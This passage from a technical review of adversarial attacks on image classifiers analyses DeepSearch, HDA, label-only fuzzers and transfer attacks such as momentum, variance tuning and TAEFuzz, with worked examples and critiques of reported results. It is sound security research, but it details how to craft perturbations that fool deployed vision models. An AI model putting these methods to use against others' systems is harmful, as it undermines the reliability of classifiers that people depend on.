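| QL-NES | 62.4% / 2,157 / 2.58% | 52.8% / 1,360 / 1.24% | 90.3% / 2,300 / 1.83% |
| Bandits | 99.2% / 762 / 3.43% | 92.6% / 838 / 2.66% | 92.1% / 930 / 2.15% |
| SimBA | 84.7% / 1,675 / 4.65% | 71.6% / 1,311 / 3.36% | 61% / 4,379 / 3.15% |
| Parsimonious | 100% / 337 / 4.59% | 100% / 339 / 3.36% | 98.3% / 660 / 3.16% |
| DeepSearch | 100% / 229 / 1.89% | 100% / 247 / 1.64% | 99.3% / 561 / 1.50% |

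Parsimonious uses the full 8 levels, and DeepSearch's distances are a little under half as large, at roughly 3 to 4 levels. Against adversarially trained networks, DeepSearch succeeded on 83.1% of SVHN images and 47.7% of CIFAR-10 images, compared with 78.9% and 47.4% for Parsimonious. DeepSearch's perturbations were larger on these networks, averaging between 5 and 6 levels. There was no such test on ImageNet because no suitable adversarially trained network was publicly available.

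The query counts and the distances describe different stages of the attack. Zhang and colleagues stopped counting queries at the first success, so 247 queries on CIFAR-10 produce a perturbation of 8 levels, and reaching 4 takes an unreported number more. Some of the lead in distance therefore comes from extra queries that the other attacks did not get. Those attacks might have gained at least as much from bisection, since it works on any adversarial image.

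QL-NES has a low average distance on CIFAR-10 for a different reason. The average covers only the 52.8% of images on which it succeeded, presumably the easiest ones. On the images where both DeepSearch and QL-NES succeeded, their average distances were practically the same (1.2% for DeepSearch).

DeepSearch's perturbations are the most subtle only when measured by L∞. Measured by L2, they were larger than those of QL-NES and Bandits on all five networks, and larger than those of SimBA on all but the undefended SVHN network. On ImageNet, the L2 distance was 3.05% of the image's L2 norm for DeepSearch and 0.67% for SimBA, though SimBA failed on 39% of the images. DeepSearch's L2 distances are large because it moves every pixel to an extreme of its allowed range, and L2 counts the changes to all pixels, while L∞ counts only the largest change.

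DeepSearch has no seed queue or coverage measure. The DeepSearch paper calls the method a fuzzer because feedback from earlier mutants guides later ones, but competing attacks also use feedback this way.

### When only the label is visible

DeepSearch needs scores to compare changes. In the two-pixel example, all four single changes return the same label as the original, so a fuzzer that receives only labels cannot rank them. In *ADBA*, Wang, Zuo and colleagues nevertheless regard label-only attacks as the most critical threat in real applications.

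*Fuzzing-based hard-label black-box attacks against machine learning models* (Qin and Yue, 2022) proposes two fuzzers for this case. AdvFuzzer explores multiple paths between a source image and a guidance image, while LocalFuzzer explores the space near a given input. Both also appear in Qin's doctoral thesis, *Adversarial machine learning in computer vision* (2021).

A guidance image makes up for the missing signal if the model puts it in a different class from the source image. The label must then change somewhere along every path between the two images, and bisection can find such a point. Ten queries locate it to within about a thousandth of the path's length.

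The choice of path matters, as the two-pixel classifier shows. Suppose the guidance image is (60, 34), which has a margin of −0.90.

| Path from (120, 64) to (60, 34) | First misclassified image | L∞ distance from the source |
|---|---|---|
| pixel 1 first, then pixel 2 | (109, 64) | 11 |
| both together, in a straight line | (104, 56) | 16 |
| pixel 2 first, then pixel 1 | (89, 34) | 31 |

The best path gives a perturbation about a third the size of the worst. No path reaches the optimum of 7 levels at (113, 71), because the second pixel must get brighter and the guidance image is darker there. A local search around (109, 64) could find that direction. This is a good reason to combine path search with local search, but the example doesn't show how well Qin and Yue's fuzzers combine them on real images, where the number of possible paths is enormous.

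### A genetic search with two fitness functions

Hierarchical distribution-aware testing (HDA) again uses class probabilities, with more emphasis on image quality. In *Hierarchical Distribution-Aware Testing of Deep Learning*, Huang, Zhao and colleagues (2022) first choose seeds that are both typical of the data and likely to be fragile. They estimate how typical an image is from the density of training images around it in a compressed feature space. They estimate fragility by measuring how close the model's output for the image is to its output for any image with another label.

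The mutation stage is a genetic algorithm. It makes 1,000 copies of the seed, adds random noise to each, picks the fitter ones as parents, mixes the pixels of each pair to make two children, and alters some of the children's pixels at random. Every image stays within an L∞ limit r. Huang and colleagues derive r from the smallest distance between images of different classes, so that no mutant should truly belong to another class. The limit is about 25 pixel levels on MNIST and just under 8 on SVHN and CIFAR-10.

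The algorithm alternates between two measures of fitness:

F₁ = J, and F₂ = J + α·L.

J is the highest probability of any wrong class minus the probability of the right one, so it is positive for an adversarial example. L measures image quality, for example as the negative of the mean squared pixel change. The algorithm selects parents by F₁ until most of the population is adversarial, then by F₂. It switches back to F₁ if too many images stop being adversarial.

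Using F₂ as the only measure can favour images that the model still classifies correctly. For example, when α = 1, image A with J = 0.30 and a quality penalty of 0.50 has an F₂ of −0.20, image B with 0.05 and 0.10 has −0.05, and image C with −0.02 and 0.01 has −0.03. C scores highest, although the model misclassifies only A and B. Huang and colleagues saw this effect in their tests. When they raised α, the share of adversarial images fell to zero in an ordinary genetic algorithm that used only F₂, but stayed at about 60% with the two measures.

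The selection formula doesn't work as written. Each image's probability of becoming a parent is its fitness divided by the total fitness, but F₁ is mostly negative at the start. If two images had fitness values of −0.9 and −0.1, the worse one would become a parent with probability 0.9. The code presumably rescales the values first.

### What the genetic search achieves and costs

The main comparison uses Fréchet Inception Distance (FID), which measures how much the feature statistics of the altered images differ from those of the originals. A lower FID is better. The MNIST values are on a different scale because they come from another network. Each cell gives the success rate and then the FID. All three methods used randomly chosen seeds.

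| Method | MNIST | SVHN | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Projected gradient descent | 42.2% / 0.71 | 95.1% / 106.6 | 100% / 96.1 |
| Fuzzing guided by neuron coverage | 0.02% / 0.80 | 1.4% / 101.0 | 15.0% / 87.9 |
| HDA | 20.8% / 0.09 | 84.3% / 91.4 | 100% / 62.6 |

Choosing its own seeds raised HDA's success rate to 67.6% on MNIST and 98.9% on SVHN. On CIFAR-10, the quality term accounts for most of the improvement in FID. In a separate test, the genetic algorithm's FID was 96.4 without the quality term, 65.7 with mean squared error as the term and 76.3 with structural similarity.

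The comparison has some weak points. Projected gradient descent does not minimize the perturbation within the limit, so it was bound to do worse on image quality. Its success rate on MNIST was also at a disadvantage, because ten steps of 2 levels can change a pixel by at most 20, and the limit was about 25. The figures for the coverage-guided fuzzer are harder to interpret. Huang and colleagues define success as the share of seeds that led to an adversarial example, but also describe it as a share of the generated images. With 100 seeds for each of ten models, one successful seed would give 0.1%, so the fuzzer's 0.02% must be a share of images unless there were many more seeds. The fuzzer may therefore have succeeded on more than 0.02% of seeds.

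HDA also reduces the average change much more than the largest change. On SVHN, its examples had an average L∞ distance of 0.029 on the 0–1 scale, just under the limit of 0.03. This is expected because the algorithm rewards a low mean squared error and treats L∞ only as a limit.

Huang and colleagues report that HDA, which has no access to gradients, found significantly more adversarial examples than three gradient attacks on adversarially trained models. A difference in seeds may explain this surprising result. HDA's images also came from denser regions of the data, which suggests that it used its own selected seeds while the attacks did not, and HDA selects seeds that are more fragile.

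Scoring about 1,000 images in each of up to 500 iterations can take half a million queries for a single seed. Huang and colleagues report running times rather than query counts. On CIFAR-10, HDA took about 350 seconds and projected gradient descent about 9. So many queries are acceptable for a developer who tests a model in-house, but hardly for anyone who pays per query or has to get past a detector that looks for suspicious query sequences.

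### Comparison with attacks from 2025 and 2026

According to *GreedyPixel* (2025), attacks that rely on queries alone, as all these fuzzers do, converge slowly and use a lot of resources on high-resolution images. The paper's method resembles DeepSearch in choosing a change for each pixel, but it uses a surrogate model to set the order in which pixels are processed. It is also greedy, so the loss never moves in the wrong direction. In the example where DeepSearch alternates between two images, a greedy search would raise the first pixel and then, because raising the second would no longer help, lower the second and succeed.

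Attacks that use only the model's predicted labels have also improved a lot. *Accelerating Targeted Hard-Label Adversarial Attacks in Low-Query Black-Box Settings* (2025) starts from an image of the target class and moves towards the source, much like searching along AdvFuzzer's paths in reverse. It uses the edges in the image to make fast progress early, and needs 251 queries on average to cut the distance between the two images by 60%. The result is still far from imperceptible, since two photographs that start a typical 50 levels per pixel apart would still differ by about 20.

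Another family of label-only attacks changes every pixel by a fixed amount and flips the signs of those changes. According to *Low-Cost Hard-Label Adversarial Attack with Theoretical Foundations* (2026), these attacks in effect approximate the sign of the true gradient. DeepSearch computes this sign from the model's scores, and its result is exact for linear models, so the two approaches differ mainly in how much information each query returns.

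These results do not rank the methods. DeepSearch averaged 229 to 561 queries on undefended networks, well within the 1,000 that Vassilev and colleagues give as a typical ceiling for recent techniques. However, it uses the model's scores, counts any wrong label as a success and excludes refinement from its query count, whereas the edge-based attack uses only labels and has to reach a chosen class. The edge-based attack and the method in Wang's *Decision Only Adversarial Editing with Diffusion Models* (2026) were compared with other label-only attacks, not with fuzzers. HDA's budget is in a very different range.

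Wang's method edits the image with a generative model, guided only by whether each attempt succeeded. When allowed a similar number of queries, it leaves fewer visible artifacts than two older label-only attacks that change pixels directly. Wang also found its transferability competitive with that of related methods that use the classifier's scores or gradients.

Zhang and colleagues did not measure transfer for DeepSearch, nor did Huang and colleagues for HDA. Qin mentions no transfer result in the thesis abstract on AdvFuzzer and LocalFuzzer. The omission is understandable because an attacker who can query the target does not need transfer, but it leaves open whether the images would fool any other model.

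The refined images may not transfer to other models. DeepSearch's last step moves an image back toward the original until it only just fools the model under test. Suppose a second model gives the original two-pixel image the same margin of 0.30 but has weights of 0.02 and −0.02. The unrefined image, 8 levels away, has a margin of −0.02 on this model and fools it, but the refined image, 7 levels away, has a margin of 0.02 and does not. HDA's second fitness measure similarly trades some of the model's confidence in the wrong class for a cleaner image.

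## How a surrogate model is used to make examples that transfer

A tester who cannot query the target model has to build an example on a surrogate and hope that the target makes the same mistake. *TAEFuzz* automates the building of these examples for image classifiers. Its generator extends two earlier gradient attacks, both designed to keep examples from overfitting the surrogate.

### Why different models share mistakes

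The simplest explanation for transfer is that models trained for the same task have similar boundaries between classes, so an image that crosses one model's boundary has often crossed another's too. The review *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019) cites supporting measurements in which two models' boundaries were, on average, closer to each other than the images were to the boundaries, even for adversarially trained models. For example, if a photograph is 7 levels from the surrogate's boundary and the target's boundary is one level further on, a perturbation of just over 8 levels in that direction makes both models misclassify it.

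A second explanation for transfer, summarised in *Generating Adversarial Examples with Controllable Non-transferability* (2020), is that the directions in which an image can become adversarial span a space of many dimensions around it. The more dimensions this space has, the more likely two models' spaces are to overlap.

Neither account explains why the models agree. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (2019) traces the agreement to the data. Images contain non-robust features, which are patterns that predict the class well but that a tiny perturbation can overwrite. Models trained on separate samples of the same data tend to learn the same non-robust features. In the main experiment, new networks were trained only on perturbed images, each labelled with the wrong class that the perturbation aimed for. The networks still learned to classify ordinary test images, so the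 perturbations must have carried real information about those classes.

*Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) disputes which features models share most, hypothesizing that robust features, which survive small perturbations, are more universal. Examples made on a slightly robust classifier transferred better than those made on a standard one, and much better in targeted tests. Making the surrogate more robust reduced transfer again. These results are compatible if a slightly robust model ignores only the most fragile patterns and still relies on many fairly brittle ones.

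None of these explanations makes transfer inevitable. *The Space of Transferable Adversarial Examples* (2017) derives sufficient conditions for transfer when an image is shifted along the difference between the classes' average images, a perturbation that needs no surrogate. The shift fools a model with some probability if the model's internal features preserve that direction well enough. The paper also constructs a task on which adversarial examples do not transfer between linear and quadratic models.

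Similarity between models cannot fully explain transfer, because similarity is symmetric and transfer is not. In *The Relationship Between Network Similarity and Transferability of Adversarial Attacks* (2025), AlexNet, an old and simple network, was the best surrogate for 8 of 14 attacks and also the hardest target for 8 of 14. Large networks such as DenseNet-201 were among the worst surrogates. A simple network may have fewer peculiarities for a perturbation to exploit. TAEFuzz uses standard Inception and ResNet models as surrogates, which are neither especially simple nor trained to be robust.

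### Why many examples fail on other models

*Boosting Adversarial Attacks with Momentum* (Dong, Liao and colleagues, 2017) compares making an adversarial example to training a model. The pixels correspond to the parameters, the surrogate to the training data, and transfer to performance on new data. An attack can therefore overfit by exploiting details that only the surrogate has.

In experiments with Inception-v3 as the surrogate, the iterated gradient sign attack fooled the surrogate every time, while the single-step attack fooled it 72.3% of the time. But the single-step attack transferred better to a related model, Inception-v4, fooling it 28.2% of the time, compared with 22.8% for the iterated attack. The iterated attack's success rate on other models fell gradually as the number of iterations rose from one to ten.

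Dong and colleagues attribute the decline to holes, which are small regions where only one model errs. Suppose that brightening a patch by 5 to 6 levels, or by more than 11, makes the surrogate misclassify an image, while the target misclassifies it only above 12. An attack that increases the surrogate's loss in small steps reaches the hole at 5 first and may stop there, producing an image that fools the surrogate but not the target.

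It is hard to predict whether a particular example will transfer. In *Who's Afraid of Adversarial Transferability?* (2021), very few source images had an average transfer rate of 0.8 or more, and none exceeded 0.6 in targeted tests. The methods below raise the average transfer rate but don't guarantee that an example made from any single image will transfer.

### Momentum

Dong and colleagues' remedy, MI-FGSM, adds up the gradients of successive steps instead of using only the latest one:

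gₜ₊₁ = μ·gₜ + ∇J(xₜ, y) / ‖∇J(xₜ, y)‖₁,

xₜ₊₁ = xₜ + α·sign(gₜ₊₁).

Gradient sizes vary a lot from step to step, so the attack divides each gradient by its L1 norm to put them all on the same scale. The decay factor μ sets how much past gradients count. The best value was about 1. When μ equals 1, the attack sums all the normalized gradients so far.

The table follows one pixel through five steps with μ = 1 and α = 1.6. The gradients are in arbitrary units.

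| Step | Gradient | Move without momentum | Running sum | Move with momentum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +5 | +1.6 | +5 | +1.6 |
| 2 | +3 | +1.6 | +8 | +1.6 |
| 3 | −4 | −1.6 | +4 | +1.6 |
| 4 | +2 | +1.6 | +6 | +1.6 |
| 5 | −1 | −1.6 | +5 | +1.6 |
| Total | | +1.6 | | +8.0 |

With momentum, the pixel keeps changing in the same direction despite the two gradient reversals. Dong and colleagues found that momentum made successive perturbations point in more similar directions, and the attack's success rate on Inception-v4 rose to 48.8%. They argue that steadier steps help the image escape poor local maxima of the surrogate's loss.

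The paper also mentions another possible explanation for the results in the table. A pixel whose value keeps changing in the same direction uses more of its budget, so the perturbation has a larger L2 norm at the same L∞ limit, and larger perturbations transfer better. Separating the two effects would require comparing the attacks at equal L2 norm as well as at the same L∞ limit.

### Variance tuning

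Momentum only uses points that the attack has already visited. Wang and He (2021), in *Enhancing the Transferability of Adversarial Attacks through Variance Tuning*, also use the gradients at random points nearby. At each step, their attack, VMI-FGSM, adds noise to the current image to make N neighbours x¹ to xᴺ and computes

V(xₜ) = (1/N)·Σᵢ ∇J(xⁱ, y) − ∇J(xₜ, y).

Wang and He call V the gradient variance, although it is not a variance in the statistical sense. It is the average gradient of the neighbours minus the gradient at the image itself. The next step adds V to its own gradient before normalising and accumulating:

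gₜ₊₁ = μ·gₜ + (∇J(xₜ, y) + V(xₜ₋₁)) / ‖∇J(xₜ, y) + V(xₜ₋₁)‖₁.

If the gradient has changed little since the previous step, the two single-image gradients nearly cancel, leaving roughly the neighbours' average. In the example with the hole, a region one level wide would barely affect an average over a few levels on either side, so the attack would be more likely to continue to 12 and beyond.

The default settings are N = 20 neighbours and noise of up to 1.5 times ε. At ε = 16, each pixel of a neighbour can differ from the current image by up to 24 levels, which is outside the budget. This is allowed because the neighbours are used only to compute gradients and are never output. Noise of just a fifth of ε helped noticeably. Transfer to ordinary models peaked at 1.5 times ε, while transfer to adversarially trained models was still rising at that level. Using more than 20 neighbours brought little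 further gain.

Wang, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification*, tested dozens of later attacks under common settings and also concluded that gradients from several points around the current image improve transfer, as does ending where the loss is high over a wide area. An example in such an area still works if the target's decision boundary is slightly offset from the surrogate's. They also found that several attacks published after variance tuning performed worse than it did.

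### TAEFuzz's neighbours at several radii

TAEFuzz criticises variance tuning for sampling neighbours that all lie at about the same distance from the image. This is true even though the noise is random, because an image has so many pixels. For noise drawn uniformly between −d and +d, the L2 distance between a neighbour and a colour image of width W and height H is close to d·√(W·H). For a 299 × 299 image, this distance typically varies by less than 0.1%, so the neighbours differ almost entirely in direction.

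TAEFuzz draws neighbours on N shells instead, with M neighbours on each. One untargeted step works as follows:

1. For each radius r, add random noise between −dᵣ and +dᵣ to the current image M times.
2. Compute the loss gradient at each neighbour on the surrogate and divide it by its L1 norm.
3. Average the M normalised gradients to get one vector nᵣ per radius.
4. Normalise again and average over the radii: n = (1/N)·Σᵣ nᵣ/‖nᵣ‖₁.
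5. Add momentum: gₜ = μ·gₜ₋₁ + n/‖n‖₁.
6. Take a signed step: xₜ₊₁ = Clip(xₜ + α·sign(gₜ)).

Clip keeps the perturbation within either the usual budget or a limit for each pixel that TAEFuzz can derive from the surrounding pixels. Unlike variance tuning, this procedure never uses the gradient at the current image.

The first normalisation can change the direction of a step. Suppose three neighbours of a two-pixel image have the gradients (8, −2), (−0.1, 0.3) and (−0.1, 0.3). Their plain sum is (7.8, −1.4), so the second pixel gets darker, even though only the first neighbour's gradient is negative for that pixel. After normalisation, the gradients are (0.8, −0.2), (−0.25, 0.75) and (−0.25, 0.75), which add up to (0.3, 1.3), so the second pixel gets brighter.

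Giving each neighbour's gradient equal weight is useful because the cross-entropy gradient shrinks as the surrogate's probability for the true class approaches one. Without normalisation, the neighbours with lower true-class probabilities would mostly determine the direction. A possible drawback is that normalisation gives the same weight to a near-zero gradient, which may be little more than numerical noise.

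The second normalisation does the same for the radii. The gradients at neighbours on a wide shell probably point in more varied directions, so they partly cancel and their average is shorter. Rescaling prevents the inner shells from dominating.

### The published settings and their cost

TAEFuzz uses ε = 16 and ten steps for untargeted examples, so the step size α is 16/10 = 1.6. Multiplying α by the radius factor of 1.8 gives a base noise width of 2.88 pixel levels. The generator multiplies this width by six evenly spaced factors up to 3. The table also includes variance tuning for comparison.

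| Noise source | Range per pixel | L2 distance at 299 × 299 |
|---|---|---|
| TAEFuzz, factor 0.5 | ±1.44 | about 431 |
| factor 1.0 | ±2.88 | about 861 |
| factor 1.5 | ±4.32 | about 1,292 |
| factor 2.0 | ±5.76 | about 1,722 |
| factor 2.5 | ±7.20 | about 2,153 |
| factor 3.0 | ±8.64 | about 2,583 |
| Variance tuning | ±24 | about 7,176 |

Ji and colleagues say that TAEFuzz's several radii expand the search space. These numbers fit poorly with that explanation, because TAEFuzz's outermost shell is only about a third as far out as variance tuning's single one. TAEFuzz's success also peaked at a maximum factor of about 3 and declined as the factor rose to 10 (±28.8 levels), whereas Wang and He found that wider noise kept helping variance tuning up to ±24. TAEFuzz's code may scale the noise differently from its pseudocode. If it does not, the improvement over variance tuning comes from something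 other than a wider search, perhaps the normalisation or sampling closer to the image.

As direct evidence that TAEFuzz's neighbours are diverse, Ji and colleagues show heat maps of the image regions that drive the surrogate's prediction. The maps vary more among these neighbours than among those from variance tuning, but the comparison covers only three neighbours per method.

Sampling ten neighbours at each of six radii requires 60 gradients per step, or 600 per image. Variance tuning with 20 neighbours requires 21 per step, including the one at the current image, or 210 per image. The first method therefore needs about 2.9 times as many gradients, which is close to the reported threefold difference in running time.

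TAEFuzz's extra gradients probably explain little of its gain, since Wang and He gained little from going beyond 20 neighbours. TAEFuzz's success rate rose with both the number of radii and the number of neighbours per radius, especially on adversarially trained targets, but raising either one also raises the total number of gradients. A fair test would give variance tuning 60 neighbours, but Ji and colleagues left it at 20. Perturbation size probably doesn't explain the gain either, since TAEFuzz's perturbations on Inception-v3 were only about 5% larger in L2 norm than variance tuning's.

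Another version of TAEFuzz combines the generator with three image transformations from earlier attacks. One randomly resizes and pads the image before computing the gradient. Another smooths the gradient, which approximates averaging gradients over slightly shifted copies of the image. The third averages gradients over copies with all pixel values divided by 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16. Gu and colleagues say such transformations are meant to prevent overfitting to the surrogate, so they address the same problem as the random neighbours. The five scaled copies alone would raise the number of gradients per image from 600 to 3,000.

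### Targeted examples need a different step

An untargeted example only has to leave the region of the true class, but a targeted one has to land in the target class's region on every model. *Patch-wise++ Perturbation for Adversarial Targeted Attacks* (Gao, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) illustrates this with a photograph of a food market. After a targeted attack on Inception-v3, that model classified the picture as a bearskin hat with 99.93% confidence. Five other models still classified it as a food market, and none of them had the hat among its top five predictions.

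Targeted attacks therefore usually combine several surrogates. Dong and colleagues compared three ways of combining models and found that averaging the raw scores (logits) transferred better than averaging the probabilities or the losses. For targeted examples, TAEFuzz uses five surrogates and takes 20 steps instead of ten, so it computes 1,200 gradients per image, each of which requires a pass through all five models. The step size α shrinks to 0.8, and the base noise width shrinks to 1.44 if the noise formula stays the same.

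TAEFuzz drops momentum when it makes targeted examples. Ji and colleagues argue that summed gradients point less precisely at the target class and give weaker results. This cannot be true in general, because Dong and colleagues won the targeted track of a 2017 competition with an attack that used momentum. Step size may explain the difference. Dong and colleagues took small steps, while the method TAEFuzz adopts takes very large ones, and momentum could easily carry a large step past the intended region.

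That method comes from an earlier paper by the same group as the bearskin example. Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Patch-wise Attack for Fooling Deep Neural Network*, start from the observation that different models rely on different regions of an image, and that a pixel's effect depends on its surroundings. Changes that cover whole patches should therefore affect more models than changes to scattered pixels. Their attack multiplies the step size by an amplification factor b and passes on whatever exceeds the budget to the neighbouring pixels. In the targeted form, the update is

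xₜ₊₁ = Clip(xₜ − b·α·sign(∇J(xₜ, t)) − γ·sign(W ∗ C)).

C is the overflow, the part of each pixel's accumulated change that exceeds ε. W ∗ C spreads the overflow over the surrounding pixels with a small kernel W, and γ sets the size of the resulting change.

With a limit of ε = 16 levels, α = 0.8 and b = 10, each step changes a pixel by αb = 8 levels. After three steps in the same direction, the pixel has changed by 24 levels, 8 more than allowed. Clipping alone would discard this excess. The projection instead uses a 3 × 3 kernel to divide it equally among the eight neighbouring pixels, so each receives a share of 1 level. The sign function keeps only the direction of that share, and each neighbour moves by γ, which is 6.4 levels in Gao and colleagues' settings. An excess of 0.8 levels would therefore move the neighbours just as far as an excess of 8.

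TAEFuzz uses its averaged gradient n in this update and replaces the uniform kernel with a Gaussian one. Its formula has plus signs, which would push the image away from the target class. Gao and colleagues use minus signs, so the plus signs are presumably a misprint, unless the code reverses the sign of the loss.

TAEFuzz's formulas also omit a step that Gao and colleagues consider important, dividing the averaged logits by a temperature above 1 before the softmax. Suppose that five models give the target class logits of 20, 2, 1, 1 and 1, and each gives the true class a logit of 3. The averages are 5 and 3, so the combined probability of the target class is 0.88 and the loss is low, although four of the five models still rank the true class higher. With a temperature of 10, the probability drops to 0.55, which leaves more loss for the attack to reduce. In the food market example, an attack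 on five surrogates without this adjustment produced an image that the sixth model classified as "bookshop". With the adjustment, the sixth model classified the image as the hat with 95.91% confidence.

Twenty steps may also be too few. Wang, Ge and colleagues' benchmark gives targeted attacks 300 steps and untargeted ones ten.

### Whether TAEFuzz is a fuzzer

Ji and colleagues define fuzzing broadly, as finding errors by generating random and unexpected test cases. They write that traditional fuzzers take feedback directly from the model under test, while TAEFuzz takes it from a surrogate. They also describe earlier transfer attacks, including MI-FGSM, as using gradient feedback to fuzz images. But MI-FGSM makes no random choices, so a definition that includes it would cover almost every iterative attack.

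TAEFuzz lacks most of the fuzzing loop found in AFL or DeepHunter. It takes each image from its pool once, runs a fixed number of steps and saves the last result. It does not add anything it discovers to the pool or use a coverage measure to choose what to keep. The pseudocode does not check whether the saved image fools even the surrogate. The tester applies the oracle only afterwards, by running the finished images on the target.

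TAEFuzz also uses random mutation differently from DeepHunter, where a mutant is a test case and may become the parent of others. TAEFuzz uses its 600 noisy neighbours only to estimate a direction, and discards each one after computing its gradient. The randomness affects the final image only through small differences in that estimate.

TAEFuzz is better described as a transfer attack presented as a testing tool. Ji and colleagues compare their generator with other gradient attacks, not with fuzzers, which fits this description. They argue that earlier studies had already found that the iterated gradient sign attack exposes more errors than DeepHunter or DeepXplore.

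A queue could still be useful for transfer. A fuzzer with several surrogates might keep a mutant whenever it fools a model that its parent did not, much as AFL keeps an input that reaches a new edge. None of the fuzzers described so far does this. Ji and colleagues plan to investigate whether mutation approaches would help to push examples beyond the errors that models have in common.

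## How well the examples transfer to other models

TAEFuzz saves its images without checking whether they fool anything, so their value depends on what happens when a tester runs them on other models. The usual test has four steps:

1. Choose images that all the models in the test classify correctly.
2. Make one adversarial example from each image on the surrogate.
3. Run every example on target models that played no part in making it.
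4. For each target, divide the number of misclassified examples by the total. In a targeted test, count only the examples that land in the chosen class.

If 904 of 1,000 examples fool a target model, the attack success rate (ASR) on that target is 90.4%. Testers usually also measure the ASR on the surrogate, the model used to generate the examples. This white-box rate shows how many examples fool the model they were made on.

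Skipping step 1 can make a target model look weaker than it is. On one adversarially trained model in the February 2026 benchmark by Wang and colleagues, the plain iterated gradient sign attack has an ASR of 39.7%, the momentum attack 40.6% and the variance tuning attack 41.9%. But 24 of the benchmark's 25 targeted attacks succeed on this model at most 0.3% of the time. Most of the 40% therefore probably comes from images that the model gets wrong without any perturbation, and only the few points above that error rate measure the attack.

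### TAEFuzz's results on Inception and ResNet models

For untargeted examples, Ji and colleagues used 1,000 images from ImageNet and 2,000 from Tiny-ImageNet, nearly all of which their models classify correctly. They tested ten models, six of which had ordinary training: Inception-v3, Inception-v4, Inception-ResNet-v2 and three ResNets with 50, 101 and 152 layers. The other four are adversarially trained versions of Inception-v3 and Inception-ResNet-v2. The table shows the ASR on ImageNet for examples made on Inception-v3 at ε = 16.

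| Target | Momentum | Variance tuning | TAEFuzz's generator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inception-v3 (the surrogate) | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Inception-v4 | 44.9% | 71.5% | 90.4% |
| ResNet-152 | 32.3% | 57.7% | 82.7% |
| Inc-v3-ens3 (adversarially trained) | 13.5% | 32.4% | 67.6% |
| IncRes-v2-ens (adversarially trained) | 6.6% | 17.9% | 46.7% |

All three attacks look perfect on the surrogate, but their success on other models varies widely. TAEFuzz's generator had its largest gain on the adversarially trained targets, where it beat the best of five older attacks by 17.7 to 37.1 percentage points across four surrogates. On the ordinary models, the improvement was up to 22.4 points.

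The rates also depend on the dataset. On Tiny-ImageNet, momentum alone fooled Inception-v4 82.7% of the time, almost twice its rate on ImageNet. TAEFuzz's generator reached 99.4%. Against Inc-v3-ens3, variance tuning reached 59.1% and TAEFuzz 91.2%.

Ji and colleagues ran each experiment 20 times and marked differences as significant at the 0.01 level. Repeating the experiments reduces the risk that a result came from a chance selection of random neighbours, but it does not show that the result would hold for other models, because every run used the same ten models.

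The choice of settings may bias the comparison. Ji and colleagues chose the number of radii, the number of neighbours and the maximum noise factor based on success against eight of the nine unseen models in the table's full version, while the older attacks kept the settings from their own papers. The effect is probably small, because the gain over the best older attack on ResNet-152, the one model left out of the tuning, was 22.3 points, about as large as on the other two ResNets.

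### Where the gain shrinks

Even older attacks transfer well from ResNet-101 to similar ResNets. Momentum alone fools ResNet-50 87.9% of the time, and the best older attack reaches 96.4%, only 1.3 points below TAEFuzz's 97.7%. Ji and colleagues attribute these high rates to the similar decision boundaries of the three ResNets.

White-box success can fall slightly. With Inception-ResNet-v2 as the surrogate, TAEFuzz's generator fools it 97.0% of the time, compared with 99.1% for an older attack that averages gradients over scaled copies of the image. Ji and colleagues attribute the difference to their examples targeting errors the models share, which don't exactly match the surrogate's own weaknesses. For a tester who cares about other models, the two-point loss on the surrogate is worth accepting.

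Momentum combined with the three image transformations described earlier, but without random neighbours, transfers nearly as well as TAEFuzz's generator on its own, and it needs about 50 gradients per image instead of 600. From Inception-v3, this attack reaches 85.3% on Inception-v4 and 65.1% on Inc-v3-ens3, and it ties with the generator at 46.7% on IncRes-v2-ens. With ResNet-101 or Inception-ResNet-v2 as the surrogate, it beats the generator on three of the four adversarially trained targets.

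The neighbours still help when a tester combines them with the transformations. The combination reaches a success rate of 95.2% on Inception-v4 and 92.2% on Inc-v3-ens3, compared with 90.3% and 80.2% for variance tuning with the same transformations. With four surrogates at once, variance tuning reaches 90.4% to 93.7% on the adversarially trained models, and TAEFuzz adds 3.7 to 5.6 points. This cuts the share of failed examples by more than half, for instance from 9.6% to 4.0% on IncRes-v2-ens.

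### The claim of "up to 46.1% more errors"

*TAEFuzz* reports in its abstract that its test cases discover up to 46.1% more errors. This figure is the difference in percentage points between 48.2% and 2.1% in a single targeted experiment. TAEFuzz found roughly 482 errors against 21 on 1,000 images, or about 23 times as many. A relative increase of 46.1% would have raised 2.1% to only about 3.1%.

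The experiment used five of the six ordinary models as surrogates, all but ResNet-152, and Inc-v3-ens3 as the target. The baseline was Gao and colleagues' patch-wise attack combined with image transformations. The 48.2% rate is for the version of TAEFuzz that limits changes in smooth areas. Without that limit the rate was 73.3%, so the headline gain is not the largest in the paper.

Several things besides the generator differ between the two sides of the subtraction:

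- The version behind the 48.2% had an L∞ limit of 32 instead of 16, although its extra limit on each pixel kept the average L2 norm almost the same as the baseline's.
- Going by the names of the methods, the baseline uses two of the three image transformations, while TAEFuzz uses all three, including the scaled copies.
- With 60 neighbours and five scaled copies at each of 20 steps, TAEFuzz would compute about 6,000 gradients per image on every surrogate. The baseline would compute 20.

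No targeted run combines the baseline with scaled copies, so it is unknown how much of the gain comes from the neighbours. The untargeted experiments separate the two effects, and there the neighbours contribute much less.

The same targeted experiments show that the choice of surrogates matters. When the held-out ordinary model was a ResNet, and the other two ResNets were among the surrogates, it assigned at least 90% of the examples from TAEFuzz without the visual limit to the chosen class. The rate was about 78% when the held-out model was Inception-v3 or Inception-v4.

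These adversarially trained targets are also fairly weak. They were trained on single-step gradient sign examples, an approach that Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2022) class among the weak defences in *Towards Good Practices in Evaluating Transfer Adversarial Attacks*. Targeted success rates were near zero on the adversarially trained model in Wang and colleagues' benchmark, which suggests that a high success rate on Inc-v3-ens3 is weak evidence that an attack would work against stronger adversarial training.

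### What a fair comparison requires

Many attacks improve transfer by averaging gradients over several altered copies of the image, and nearly all of them work better with more copies. Zhao and colleagues therefore gave five such attacks the same number of copies and tested them on 5,000 ImageNet images. The oldest, which randomly resizes and pads the image, beat the other four, including variance tuning, in every setting. They conclude that spatial changes work better than added noise.

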